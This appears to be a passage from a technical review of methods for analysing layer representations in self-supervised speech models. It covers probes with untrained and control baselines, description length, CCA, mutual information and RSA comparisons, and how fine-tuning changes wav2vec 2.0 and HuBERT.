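Untrained networks can even outscore trained ones. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify 40 LibriSpeech speakers from single frames, using six trained models and two untrained ones. Speaker accuracy was lower in the later layers of wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec, another model with 12 transformer layers, than in the untrained networks.

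Speaker accuracy rose with depth even in the untrained networks. Mohamed and colleagues speculate that later layers include more context, so each frame's vector comes closer to an average over the whole recording. They also suggest that speaker accuracy varies so much among the trained models because their designers had speech recognition in mind. With 40 speakers, a majority guess is correct only about 2.5% of the time, so using that baseline alone could easily have hidden the rise in the untrained networks.

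It is less certain how much of the loss comes from pre-training, because the study lists both models as "base-960h", a name also used for public versions fine-tuned for speech recognition. If those were the versions tested, fine-tuning may have removed some of the speaker information. Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, used pre-trained wav2vec 2.0 models for four languages and averaged the frames of each phone. Accuracy dropped sharply at layer 11 in the English and French models, but the paper reports scores below the untrained model's only for French, in layers 11 and 12. Accuracy dropped for phones and tones as well as speakers, so the result doesn't show that those layers discard speaker information in particular. The French model's layer-11 vectors were also unusually uniform in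 length, which Gubian and colleagues couldn't explain.

### Training on sounds other than speech

A nearly untrained model's probe score depends heavily on the property being probed. Tanibata and colleagues probed models after only 100 training steps and could already predict whether a speaker's pitch was above or below its median with an F1 of about 0.74. The F1 was 0.65 to 0.68 for phone boundaries, but only 0.18 for phone identity. By the end of pre-training, the F1 for pitch had risen to about 0.85, and the F1 for phone identity had risen to 0.76 in HuBERT and 0.83 in wav2vec 2.0. So a score of 0.8 reflects mostly training for phone identity, but not for pitch.

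If a trained model outscores an untrained one, it may have learned about speech or about sound in general. Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, compared HuBERT models trained on speech, trained on non-speech audio and left untrained, and also included filter-bank features. De Heer Kloots and colleagues also use a non-speech model as a baseline for their Dutch models.

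The test used sounds like the p in "pin", the p in "spin" and the b in "bin". The p in "spin" has no puff of air, so it sounds much like a b. A phonemic probe had to group "pin" with "spin", and a phonetic probe had to group "spin" with "bin". Both also had to recognise a third class of other sounds between an s and a vowel, so that they couldn't succeed just by detecting the s.

Both trained models scored almost perfectly in their middle layers. The untrained transformer layers did far worse, though still better than chance. On the full vectors, training on non-speech audio gave probe scores almost as high as training on speech.

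Martin and colleagues then reduced the vectors to a few principal components, the directions in which they vary most. They used control tests to choose how many to keep. A suitable representation should separate consonants from vowels and stressed vowels from unstressed ones, but shouldn't reveal whether the sound four positions away is a consonant or a vowel. With these smaller vectors, the speech-trained model did best. However, its vectors had 16 components and the non-speech model's had only 8, which may explain some of its lead. All the words also came from one speaker, so the result may partly reflect that person's pronunciation.

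### Control tasks and selectivity

A control task keeps the representation and replaces the labels with arbitrary ones, to measure how much the probe can learn by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed the method for ELMo, a text model with two recurrent layers. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech. In the control task, every distinct word received one random tag, which it kept in all sentences. "Dog" might always count as a verb and "ran" always as an adjective. The probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

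selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe's high accuracy on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo because it could learn arbitrary tags almost as well. Reducing its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

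Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to predict the part of speech.

Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks of this kind don't resemble language. The real tag of "love" depends on the sentence, but its control tag never changes, so the best way to solve the control task is to memorise each word's tag.

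### Arbitrary labels for continuous speech

Hewitt and Liang's method needs units that recur in identical form, as written words do, but no two recordings of a sound are exactly alike. A researcher could give every speech frame its own random label, but nothing learned from the training frames would apply to new ones. Every probe, large or small, would score at chance, so selectivity wouldn't show which probes memorise more. Shuffled labels, which Rahul and colleagues used with Gemma, are still a useful check for errors, since a score above chance suggests a leak between the training and test data.

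Assigning random labels to larger units causes a different problem. If each phone receives its own arbitrary number, the labels are new names for the phones, and the control task is as easy as the real one. If each word receives a random label, a probe may identify the word from the representation, as Huo and Dunbar's probes could. High accuracy on the control task would then reflect the model as well as the probe.

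*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports evidence of this problem in text models. Its method, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. It scored lower with a randomly initialised model, so the trained representation had contributed to the original score.

A control can test whether a probe relies on a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an internal state from a text model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The first control gave all states at a given position the same random label, and the second shuffled the real labels among states at the same position.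 The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

A speech study could use the speaker in place of position. If the same speakers appear in the training and test data, a researcher can shuffle the emotion labels among each speaker's recordings. Every speaker keeps the same mix of emotions, but the labels no longer match the recordings. A probe that still beats the majority guess is probably recognising voices.

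Researchers can randomise the vectors instead of the labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the two controls are equivalent for estimating mutual information. An untrained network is a different kind of control because its vectors still depend on the audio.

### Description length

Accuracy measures how well a probe does after training but not how hard the task was to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures both by treating the probe as a way to compress labels. In this setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make the message shorter.

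In the online version of the method, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, use them to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K classes, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | vectors, probe trained on earlier blocks)

Suppose Alice sends 1,000 labels from four equally common classes. Without a probe, each label takes 2 bits, for a total of 2,000 bits. With a probe, she still sends the first 100 labels at 2 bits each, or 200 bits. On representation A, the probe learns quickly, so the next 300 labels take 0.5 bits each and the last 600 take 0.2 bits each, for a total of 200 + 150 + 120 = 470 bits. On representation B, the probe learns slowly, so the same two blocks take 1.5 and 0.8 bits per label, for a total of 200 + 450 + 480 = 1,130 bits. The two probes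 could reach the same accuracy after training on all 1,000 labels, but the property is easier to learn from A.

On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov found accuracies of 97.5% for real part-of-speech tags and 91.9% for random ones. The description lengths were much further apart, at 96 and 515 kilobits. On the word-embedding layer below, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their description length was still longer (302 kilobits against 173). When random weights replaced ELMo's trained weights above the embeddings, accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while description length grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

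Description length can be measured without word types, so it suits speech better than the original control tasks do. It still needs baselines, because a short code for pitch may only mean that pitch is also easy to learn from an untrained network.

### The same models with a different probe

In *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues tested nine frozen speech models on seven tasks and repeated each task with a different type of probe. The table gives results for four of the tasks. A rank correlation of 1 means both probes put the nine models in the same order. Equal error rate is the error rate of a speaker-verification system when its false-acceptance and false-rejection rates are equal.

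| Task and score | Rank correlation | Average of nine models, first and second probe | Mel spectrogram, first and second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech recognition, WER (lower is better) | 0.97 | 5.8%, 6.5% | 22.6%, 8.9% |
| Speaker verification, equal error rate (lower is better) | 0.75 | 5.2%, 2.8% | 9.3%, 3.4% |
| Intent, accuracy | 0.66 | 62.1%, 79.0% | 12.6%, 42.3% |
| Emotion, accuracy | 0.34 | 67.7%, 73.0% | 48.5%, 65.7% |

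For emotion, the first probe averaged the frames and applied a linear classifier, and the large version of each of four models beat the Base version. With the second probe, a network with more than seven million weights, the Base version did better for every model except WavLM. The models' average lead over the mel spectrogram also fell from 19 points to 7. In speaker verification, two of the nine models did worse than the spectrogram with the second probe. A raw-sound baseline measured with one probe therefore can't be used to judge results from another.

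Even the layers that seemed most useful depended on the probe. Each system learned a weight for each layer. For emotion, the linear probe relied on layers above the ninth, while the larger one spread its weights more widely and, for data2vec, used mainly the first two layers. Zaiem and colleagues suggest that the linear probe may have used the words and the larger one the sound of the voice. They argue for larger probes because those gave better results on most tasks, but for a study of what a layer makes easy to extract, the difference in layer weights is a reason to report more than one probe.

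### Testing against many untrained networks

A single untrained network might score unusually high or low by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should test findings against many randomised networks, and more broadly that they should treat interpretability as statistical inference. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. Because the standard analysis didn't correct for the large number of tests, it found brain regions that appeared to respond to emotion.

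The proposed procedure runs the whole analysis on B randomised networks and computes

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If a trained model scores 70% and none of 20 untrained copies reaches that score, p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If one copy reaches it, p = 2/21, or about 0.095.

The paper applies this test to BERT, using 100 random versions of the network. Probes on every trained layer beat random guessing by a wide margin at predicting whether film reviews were positive or negative, but none differed significantly from probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random networks. The probes had just 1,000 and 500 sentences, so the tests could have missed a modest effect of training. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, since much of it can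 be read from the word embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

Studies that search many layers need to account for multiple tests. With 13 layers, a simple correction sets the threshold for each layer at 0.05/13, or about 0.0038, and a p-value that small requires at least 259 random networks. Comparing the trained model's best layer with the best layer of each random network needs fewer networks, because it requires only one test.

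Researchers can also randomise part of a network. In a test on Pythia-160m, a small text model, the paper kept the trained word embeddings and randomised the layers above. A linear probe on the embeddings alone predicted the locations of named places with an R² of about 0.45. This fell to about 0.38 after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained layers. A speech researcher could keep wav2vec 2.0's trained convolutional layers and randomise its transformer to measure what training the transformer adds.

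*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of test a low bar. A significant result shows that training made a property easier to decode, but several explanations of how the network works may still fit the data.

### A minimum set for a new study

Most of these baselines are cheap, because untrained networks need no pre-training and the same recordings serve for all of them. A new probing study of a speech model should include at least the following:

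- The majority guess on the test data, because uneven label counts can produce a high accuracy on their own.
- Filter-bank features with the same probe and a window of neighbouring frames, because the property may be easy to read from the sound.
- At least 20 untrained copies of the model, probed at every layer, because the architecture can raise scores without any learning and a single copy may be unrepresentative.
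- Shuffled labels, to detect leaks between the training and test data. If the same speakers appear in both, the labels should be shuffled within each speaker, to show how much a probe gains by recognising voices.
- A second probe of a different size, with the other baselines repeated, because both the ranking of models and their lead over raw sound can change.

To show that a model has learned about speech in particular, researchers also need to compare it with a version trained on other sounds. This baseline takes the most compute because it requires another round of pre-training, unless a suitable model is already public, as it was for Martin and colleagues.

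## Similarity measures that need no trained classifier

A probe's score depends partly on choices such as its size and learning rate. To avoid this dependence, *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021) studies wav2vec 2.0 without training any classifiers. It measures how closely each layer's vectors match another description of the same speech, such as its spectrogram or its phone labels.

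These measures still involve choices, and some fit weights to data. But they have fewer settings than a probe, and several have an exact solution that can be calculated directly.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Two layers can hold the same information in different coordinates. If one layer stores pitch in a single number and another spreads it over fifty, comparing the vectors number by number will miss the match. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) instead searches for the directions in which two sets of vectors agree best. Given pairs of vectors x and y that describe the same stretches of speech, it finds the weights a and b that give the highest correlation between two weighted sums:

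ρ₁ = max corr(aᵀx, bᵀy)

It then finds the next most correlated pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until it runs out of dimensions. Comparing a 768-number layer with 80 filter-bank energies gives 80 correlations.

The simplest overall score is the mean of these correlations. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, argue that the mean usually underestimates similarity, because networks often rely on only some of a layer's dimensions and the rest are close to noise. Their projection-weighted version (PWCCA) uses a weighted mean:

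PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ contains the i-th weighted sum for every example, and xⱼ contains the j-th number of the original vector for every example. The weights αᵢ add up to 1, and a direction gets more weight if it accounts for more of the original vectors. Suppose three directions have correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The plain mean is 0.5, but PWCCA is 0.63 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.74. When Morcos and colleagues mixed a shared signal with increasing amounts of noise, the plain mean fell sharply and the weighted mean stayed fairly stable. PWCCA depends on which set of vectors is used to compute the weights, so Pasad and colleagues calculated it both ways and took the average.

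CCA gives the same score after any reversible linear change to a layer's activations, such as rotating, stretching or mixing them. This suits neural networks because the next layer usually begins with a linear map, which could undo such a change. However, CCA detects only linear relations. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, its correlation with x² is zero, even though x determines x² exactly.

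With many dimensions and few examples, CCA can also find strong correlations in pure noise. In the 2025 thesis, Pasad guarded against this by fitting the weights on 80% of the data, choosing the settings on another 10% and computing the score on the remaining 10%. The layer curves had the same shape without this precaution.

### Mutual information between clusters and labels

Phone and word labels are categories, so for these Pasad and colleagues estimated mutual information. They grouped the vectors into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby vectors together, and counted how often each cluster coincided with each label:

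I(C; Y) = Σ p(c, y) log [ p(c, y) / (p(c) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of a cluster c and a label y. As an example, take 100 segments, half of them "s" and half "a", which k-means has divided into two clusters of 50. One cluster has 40 "s" and 10 "a", and the other has 10 "s" and 40 "a". Two combinations have a probability of 0.4 and two have 0.1, and chance alone would give each of them 0.25. With base-2 logarithms, the total is

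2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits

Clusters that separated the two sounds perfectly would give 1 bit.

Clustering discards detail. K-means groups vectors by whatever varies most, so if voices differ more than phones do, the clusters may correspond to speakers instead of phones. The mutual information between clusters and phones would then be low even if a linear probe could identify the phones easily.

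The number of clusters also affects the results. If every segment had its own cluster, the clusters would determine the labels perfectly in any layer, even one whose vectors held no information about the labels. The word measurements in the 2021 study used 5,000 clusters for about 6,900 test segments, so their absolute values are probably too high. The differences between layers are more trustworthy, because Pasad later varied the number of word clusters from 500 to 5,000 and found that the curves typically kept their shape.

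### Representational similarity analysis

RSA, which Chrupała and colleagues used to compare trained and untrained networks, doesn't match dimensions at all. A researcher takes the same items in two spaces, calculates how similar each pair of items is within each space, and correlates the two lists:

RSA = corr[ simX(i, j), simY(i, j) ] over all pairs i < j

A thousand recordings give 499,500 pairs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where *Representational geometry* describes a practical problem: nobody knows which unit of a computer model corresponds to which neuron or brain region. RSA solves this problem because it doesn't require that correspondence.

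*Representational Alignment between Deep Neural Networks and Human Brain in Speech Processing* (2026) uses RSA to compare a speech model's layers with EEG recordings of electrical activity at the scalp. Under one type of background noise, the similarity rose from layer 1 to layer 11 and fell at layer 12. Under another, only the first layer of the pre-trained model showed a significant match.

RSA fits no weights, but the researcher still has to choose a similarity measure. *THINGSvision*, a software toolbox for this kind of analysis, offers four. Ordinary RSA does not reweight a layer's dimensions, so those that vary most dominate the result. A property encoded in a few low-variance dimensions may barely affect the result, whereas CCA could still find those dimensions.

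### Sounds, words and meaning in wav2vec 2.0

Pasad and colleagues compared three pre-trained versions of wav2vec 2.0, called Base, Large-960 and Large-60k. The two Large models have 24 transformer layers each. Large-960 was pre-trained on the same recordings as Base, and Large-60k on 60,000 hours of audiobooks. The researchers took their test recordings from LibriSpeech's development set and normally left every frame visible to the model.

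They averaged all the frames of each word but only the middle third of each phone, because neighbouring phones affect the sound near its edges. Each comparison with mel features used about 150,000 frames. For phones, they formed 500 clusters from about 187,000 segments and measured mutual information on 7,600 others. For words, they formed the clusters from 427,000 segments covering 500 different words. They repeated each experiment on four samples of the data, and the CCA scores typically varied by less than 0.02.

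| Compared with | Measure | Highest in Base | Highest in Large-60k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mel filter banks | CCA | last convolutional and first transformer layers | fourth convolutional layer to transformer layer 2 |
| Phone labels | mutual information | layers 6–7 | layers 11 and 18–19 |
| Word labels | mutual information | similar curve to phones | layers 12–18 |
| GloVe word embeddings | CCA | layers 7–8 | layers 14–16 |

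In the Large models, the similarity to mel features peaked above 0.75. The early layers of wav2vec 2.0 had learned to compute something close to a spectrogram without being programmed to. Pasad and colleagues suggested feeding the model filter banks directly. Pasad reports that other researchers have since replaced the convolutional layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT with filter banks and got comparable performance.

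A test that uses neither clusters nor fitted weights supports the result for words. Pasad and colleagues compared 2.9 million pairs of spoken words, judging two recordings to be the same word if the cosine similarity of their vectors passed a threshold. The layers that did well on this test were also the ones with high mutual information.

The researchers used GloVe embeddings to look for meaning. These are vectors for written words, based on which words occur near each other in text, and words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. They are a rough stand-in for meaning, since GloVe gives "bank" one vector whether it refers to money or a river, and its vectors also reflect grammar. Related words such as "walk" and "walked" also sound alike, so some of the match with GloVe could come from sound.

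A second experiment partly addressed this problem. On 11 standard tests, Pasad and colleagues compared the similarity of wav2vec 2.0's word vectors with people's ratings of how similar the words' meanings are. Of the wav2vec 2.0 layers tested, layer 15 of Large-60k agreed best with the ratings. It did better than both a comparison of spellings and embeddings designed to represent how words sound, so its vectors probably contain some information about meaning. Two systems designed to learn word meaning, GloVe and the speech-based Speech2Vec, did better still.

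### Away from the input and back

Pasad and colleagues also used CCA to compare each transformer layer with the transformer's input, which is the output of the convolutional layers. The similarity fell through the first part of the network and then rose, as if the later layers were reconstructing the input. They called this pattern "autoencoder-style", after the networks that learn to compress their input and then reproduce it.

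The training task may explain why the top layers become more like the input again. During training, wav2vec 2.0 has to identify units at hidden frames, and those units come from the convolutional output. The early and middle layers can gather context, but the top layers have to produce something that resembles the missing input. BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, shows a similar pattern. After fine-tuning for speech recognition, the top layers no longer return to the input. Pasad and colleagues followed up this idea by resetting the top layers before fine-tuning.

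In Large-60k, phone information dipped around layers 13 to 17, where word information was high. The dip didn't appear in Large-960, so Pasad and colleagues attribute it to the larger training set. They suggest that these layers keep less phonetic detail because they represent longer stretches of speech.

However, a dip doesn't prove that the model has lost the information. All these measures use vectors from inside a single frame, phone or word, and the transformer can move information to frames outside that span. Choi and colleagues found that a frame in WavLM-Large also carries features of the neighbouring phones, but almost none from two phones away. Their test had limited success on the large version of wav2vec 2.0, so it is unclear whether such spreading explains the dip in that model.

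### The last two layers

In most of the CCA curves for pre-trained models, at least one of the last two layers departed from the trend of the earlier layers. When Pasad and colleagues applied the random masking used in pre-training and analysed only the masked segments, this irregularity disappeared. Phone and word information also rose in the last two layers and fell in the others.

This connects the irregularity to the training task. The reason may be that the pre-training loss is computed only at hidden frames, which leaves the last layer's output at visible frames without a direct constraint. Most studies analyse recordings with every frame visible, so they measure the top layers under conditions where the loss was never computed. This doesn't fully explain the layer below, because its output at visible frames still feeds into the last layer's output at hidden ones. Pasad and colleagues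 describe the exact relationship as unclear.

Later work found the same break with other methods. Gubian and colleagues' probes became much less accurate at layer 11 of an English wav2vec 2.0 model. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026), in *InsideSSL*, used a measure that needs no labels at all. It is the entropy of a layer's vectors:

E = −Σ λᵣ log λᵣ

Each λᵣ is the share of the total variation that lies along one direction. Entropy is high when the vectors spread over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. In most models, entropy fell gradually over the layers from about 0.82 to 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1. In wav2vec 2.0-Base, it started at a similar level but fell sharply at layer 11, almost to the level of a mel spectrogram.

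Its last two layers also became much more sensitive to noise, pitch changes and other distortions. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda suspect that the cause is the conversion of speech into discrete units during pre-training, but they can't rule out others, such as details of the optimisation. Measuring entropy separately at hidden frames would show whether the collapse is also limited to visible frames.

### Fifteen pre-trained models and an untrained baseline

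The 2021 study covered only the wav2vec 2.0 family, so it couldn't show whether its findings applied to other models. In the 2025 thesis, Pasad extended the analysis to 15 models and used randomly initialised networks as a baseline. Similarity to the input hardly changed from layer to layer in the untrained networks, so the autoencoder-style pattern comes from training, not the architecture.

The pattern also varied with what each model had learned to predict:

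| Models | Training target | Similarity to the transformer's input | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, XLSR-53 | units from the transformer's input | falls, then clearly rises | peak in intermediate layers |
| HuBERT, WavLM | clusters from an intermediate layer | falls, then rises less | highest in the final layers |
| data2vec | average of several top layers | falls, rises, then drops at the end | two peaks |
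| Whisper | text | keeps falling | peak in an intermediate layer |

XLSR-53 is a version of wav2vec 2.0 for 53 languages. Comparing wav2vec 2.0-Base with HuBERT-Base is especially useful because they were trained on the same recordings and share nearly all of their architecture. Comparing FaST-VGS with FaST-VGS+ is also informative. Both learn to match speech with pictures, but FaST-VGS+ also trains on wav2vec 2.0's contrastive task. In FaST-VGS, the representations become steadily less similar to the input from layer to layer, whereas in FaST-VGS+ they become more similar to it again in the later layers. The two models also differ in depth and training data, but this result is consistent with the training task causing the difference.

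The thesis therefore confirms the 2021 account of wav2vec 2.0, where phones are most prominent in the middle layers, but shows that it does not extend to HuBERT, where they are most prominent towards the top. *An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models* (2025) also finds phone similarity highest at or near the final layers, both in standard HuBERT models and in versions that replace the transformer with Mamba, a design that processes frames in sequence. The study also applies CCA to speakers and emotions, using vectors from specialised speaker and emotion models in place of labels. Similarity to the speaker vectors is higher in the early layers, and similarity to the emotion vectors increases towards the middle and late layers.

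For word meaning, Pasad replaced GloVe with vectors based on human annotations. Each word's vector has 41 numbers that show how often annotators assigned the word to categories such as "group" or "act". The vector for "family" is 96% "group" and 4% "act". Another set of vectors records how often each word serves as a noun, a verb and so on. Both sets are easier to interpret than GloVe, but they still give each word one vector for all contexts. Similarity to a word's pronunciation generally peaked in lower layers than similarity to its grammar or meaning. In the smaller models, grammar and meaning peaked in the same layers, so CCA gives no evidence that those models process the two in separate stages.

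### When the measures disagree

Pasad also ran several measures on the same layers of six models. For words in wav2vec 2.0-Base, the measures gave similar curves. For phones in data2vec-Base, CCA and a linear classifier showed two peaks, while mutual information peaked once, at layer 4, and then declined steadily. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pairwise similarities of items much as RSA does, also showed a single peak at layer 4. The curves may differ because CKA and the clustering used to compute mutual information depend mostly on the directions with the most variance, whereas CCA and a classifier can also pick out directions with less variance. Two papers that each used a different one of these measures could therefore reach quite different conclusions about which layers of data2vec encode phones.

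Two models can have similar CCA scores even when the information is easier to use in one than in the other. wav2vec 2.0-Base and WavLM-Base had similar CCA scores for word identity. But when Pasad averaged each word's frames and compared words by cosine similarity, WavLM did much better. Aligning each pair of recordings frame by frame, instead of averaging, reduced the gap. Cosine similarity counts every direction in the representation, including unhelpful ones that CCA can learn to ignore.

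The savings in computing time also depend on the measure. On an ordinary processor, one run of PWCCA for word labels took 4.3 seconds, compared with 85 seconds for a linear classifier and 129 seconds for mutual information. On a graphics processor, PWCCA took 1.9 seconds and the classifier 1.7. These times exclude the search for a good learning rate, which adds to the classifier's computing time.

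Pasad recommends PWCCA because it best predicted how well layers from different models would perform on practical tasks. The evidence comes from phone recognition, speech transcription and two kinds of spoken-command classification. Each task used only one type of output network, so different layers might perform best with another type.

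## Measuring the same model before and after fine-tuning

To study fine-tuning, researchers run the same recordings through a pre-trained model and a fine-tuned copy of it, and compute the same score at every layer of both. Because the two versions have the same architecture and started from the same weights, a difference between their scores could come from anything that happened during fine-tuning, including the task, the training recordings and the number of training steps.

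### How much a layer changed, and what changed in it

Researchers can compare the two versions directly, for example by measuring how similar layer 9's representations are before and after fine-tuning. This shows how much the layer changed but not which information changed. To find that out, they score how well each version encodes a property such as phones and compare the scores.

A layer can change a lot while its score on a property stays the same. Suppose a layer's vector is (1, 0) for every "s" and (0, 1) for every "a", and fine-tuning rotates the whole space by 90 degrees. The vectors become (0, 1) for "s" and (−1, 0) for "a". The cosine similarity between each vector and its earlier version is now zero, and a probe trained on the old vectors would label every "s" as "a". But a probe trained on the new vectors would separate the two sounds as well as before. CCA and RSA between the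 two versions would both be 1, CCA because it ignores reversible linear changes and RSA because the distances between items haven't changed.

A new probe can still be sensitive to the coordinates if its training penalises large weights. A penalty on squared weights, as in ridge regression, makes the probe sensitive to stretching but not to rotation. A penalty on absolute weights (L1) makes it sensitive to both.

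### wav2vec 2.0 after training on transcripts

Pasad and colleagues (2021) compared pre-trained wav2vec 2.0 models with public versions fine-tuned on 10 minutes, 100 hours and 960 hours of transcribed LibriSpeech audio. They used CCA to compare each layer before and after fine-tuning, and found that the upper layers changed most. Because rotating or stretching a layer's vectors doesn't affect CCA, fine-tuning must have changed these layers in other ways too.

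After fine-tuning, representations in the later layers kept growing less similar to the transformer's input instead of becoming more similar to it again. The irregularity in the last two layers also disappeared, as expected if the pre-training task caused it.

Fine-tuning Large-60k raised the mutual information between vectors and word labels throughout layers 19 to 24, but did not always raise phone information. Pasad and colleagues expected this, because they consider the CTC loss on characters more closely related to words than to phones. This is plausible for English, where the letters of "city" identify the word, but the letter c stands for different sounds in "city" and "cat". Measures of word meaning didn't improve nearly as much as word identity, and layer 15 still matched people's ratings of word similarity best.

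The higher word scores could partly mean that fine-tuning had moved information into a word's own frames from neighbouring ones.

Sadok and Alameda-Pineda found a similar division between lower and upper layers in data2vec when they measured curvature. They treat the vectors for successive frames as points on a path and calculate the average angle between one step and the next. A straight path has a curvature of 0, and a path that turns at right angles has a curvature of π/2. Versions fine-tuned on 10 minutes, 100 hours and 960 hours of speech had almost the same curvature up to layer 8. From layer 9 onwards, curvature was higher in the versions fine-tuned on more speech. Entropy, their measure of how many directions the vectors occupy, hardly differed between the versions.

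Rotation can't explain the difference in curvature because it leaves angles unchanged. However, developers usually train for longer when they have more transcribed speech, so the number of training steps may also have contributed.

### A Finnish model and its own predictions

A property score can also favour one version. Grósz, Getman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating wav2vec2 context representations and the effects of fine-tuning*, studied the last layer of a large wav2vec 2.0 model before and after fine-tuning on 100 hours of colloquial Finnish. The model had been pre-trained on 100,000 hours of European Parliament recordings in 23 languages, less than 5% of it Finnish. The researchers grouped the frames with k-means and compared the clusters with the characters that the fine-tuned model predicted. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the score rose from 0.15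 before fine-tuning to 0.70 afterwards.

Part of this increase comes from the comparison method. The labels are the fine-tuned model's own predictions, which its output layer computes directly from these vectors, and they include the CTC blank, which had no role in pre-training. The pre-trained clusters agreed more with clusters of the convolutional output (0.43) than with the fine-tuned clusters (0.23), which fits the return towards the input that Pasad and colleagues found.

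The pre-trained layer already contained some information about characters. When Grósz and colleagues labelled each cluster with its most common character, they recognised 16.6% of characters correctly. They also argue that the pre-trained model's accuracy on a character predicts the fine-tuned model's accuracy about as well as the character's frequency in the training data does. The correlations were 0.35 and 0.38, but with only about two dozen characters, either could be due to chance.

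Grósz and colleagues also saw a pattern in a two-dimensional map of the fine-tuned vectors that they concluded was most likely an artefact of the map. The most serious transcription errors appeared to lie near the edges of the character clusters, but a classifier trained on the full vectors had difficulty telling errors from correct characters.

### HuBERT after eight kinds of fine-tuning

In *Speech-FT*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted to fine-tune speech models without making them worse at other tasks. To measure how much worse the models become, they fine-tuned HuBERT in eight ways. They trained only a new output network for the first 10% of steps, then updated the transformer as well, keeping the convolutional layers frozen throughout.

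After each fine-tuning, they discarded the output network and froze the model. They then trained a new network for each test task that took a weighted sum of all the layers as input. The table shows three of the test tasks: phone recognition on LibriSpeech, speaker identification on VoxCeleb1 (a corpus of interviews) and emotion recognition on IEMOCAP.

| Fine-tuning task and data | Phone error rate | Speaker accuracy | Emotion accuracy |
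|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17% | 81.86% | 64.99% |
| Speech recognition, LibriSpeech | 5.35% | 72.14% | 63.82% |
| Speech recognition, TED-LIUM | 5.22% | 79.89% | 65.38% |
| Phone recognition, LibriSpeech | 2.21% | 75.60% | 63.14% |
| Phone classification, TIMIT | 10.34% | 66.34% | 61.25% |
| Speaker identification, VoxCeleb1 | 29.08% | 87.75% | 60.29% |
| Speaker identification, LibriSpeech | 14.18% | 75.52% | 59.51% |
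| Emotion recognition, IEMOCAP | 16.11% | 73.07% | 90.07% |
| Emotion recognition, CREMA-D | 6.62% | 81.48% | 64.69% |

Some results suggest that fine-tuning removes information the new task doesn't need. Fine-tuning for speech recognition on LibriSpeech lowered speaker accuracy by almost 10 points, and fine-tuning for speaker identification on VoxCeleb1 more than quintupled the phone error rate.

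Other rows don't fit this explanation. Fine-tuning HuBERT to identify speakers on LibriSpeech lowered its speaker accuracy on VoxCeleb1 by more than 6 points. Fine-tuning for phone classification on TIMIT doubled the phone error rate on LibriSpeech. The first task needs speaker information and the second needs phone information, so the tasks can't have made that information unnecessary. A more likely cause is the difference between the datasets, since VoxCeleb1 contains noisy recordings made in many places, while LibriSpeech contains audiobooks. The LibriSpeech speaker task also used only 10 hours of audio for up to 100,000 steps, so the model may have become specialised in those recordings.

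All three kinds of fine-tuning on LibriSpeech lowered speaker accuracy by 6 to 10 points. Fine-tuning for speech recognition lowered it by only 3.4 points more than fine-tuning for speaker identification did. Much of the loss may therefore have little to do with recognising words. The comparison is rough because the speech-recognition task used ten times as much audio and half the learning rate.

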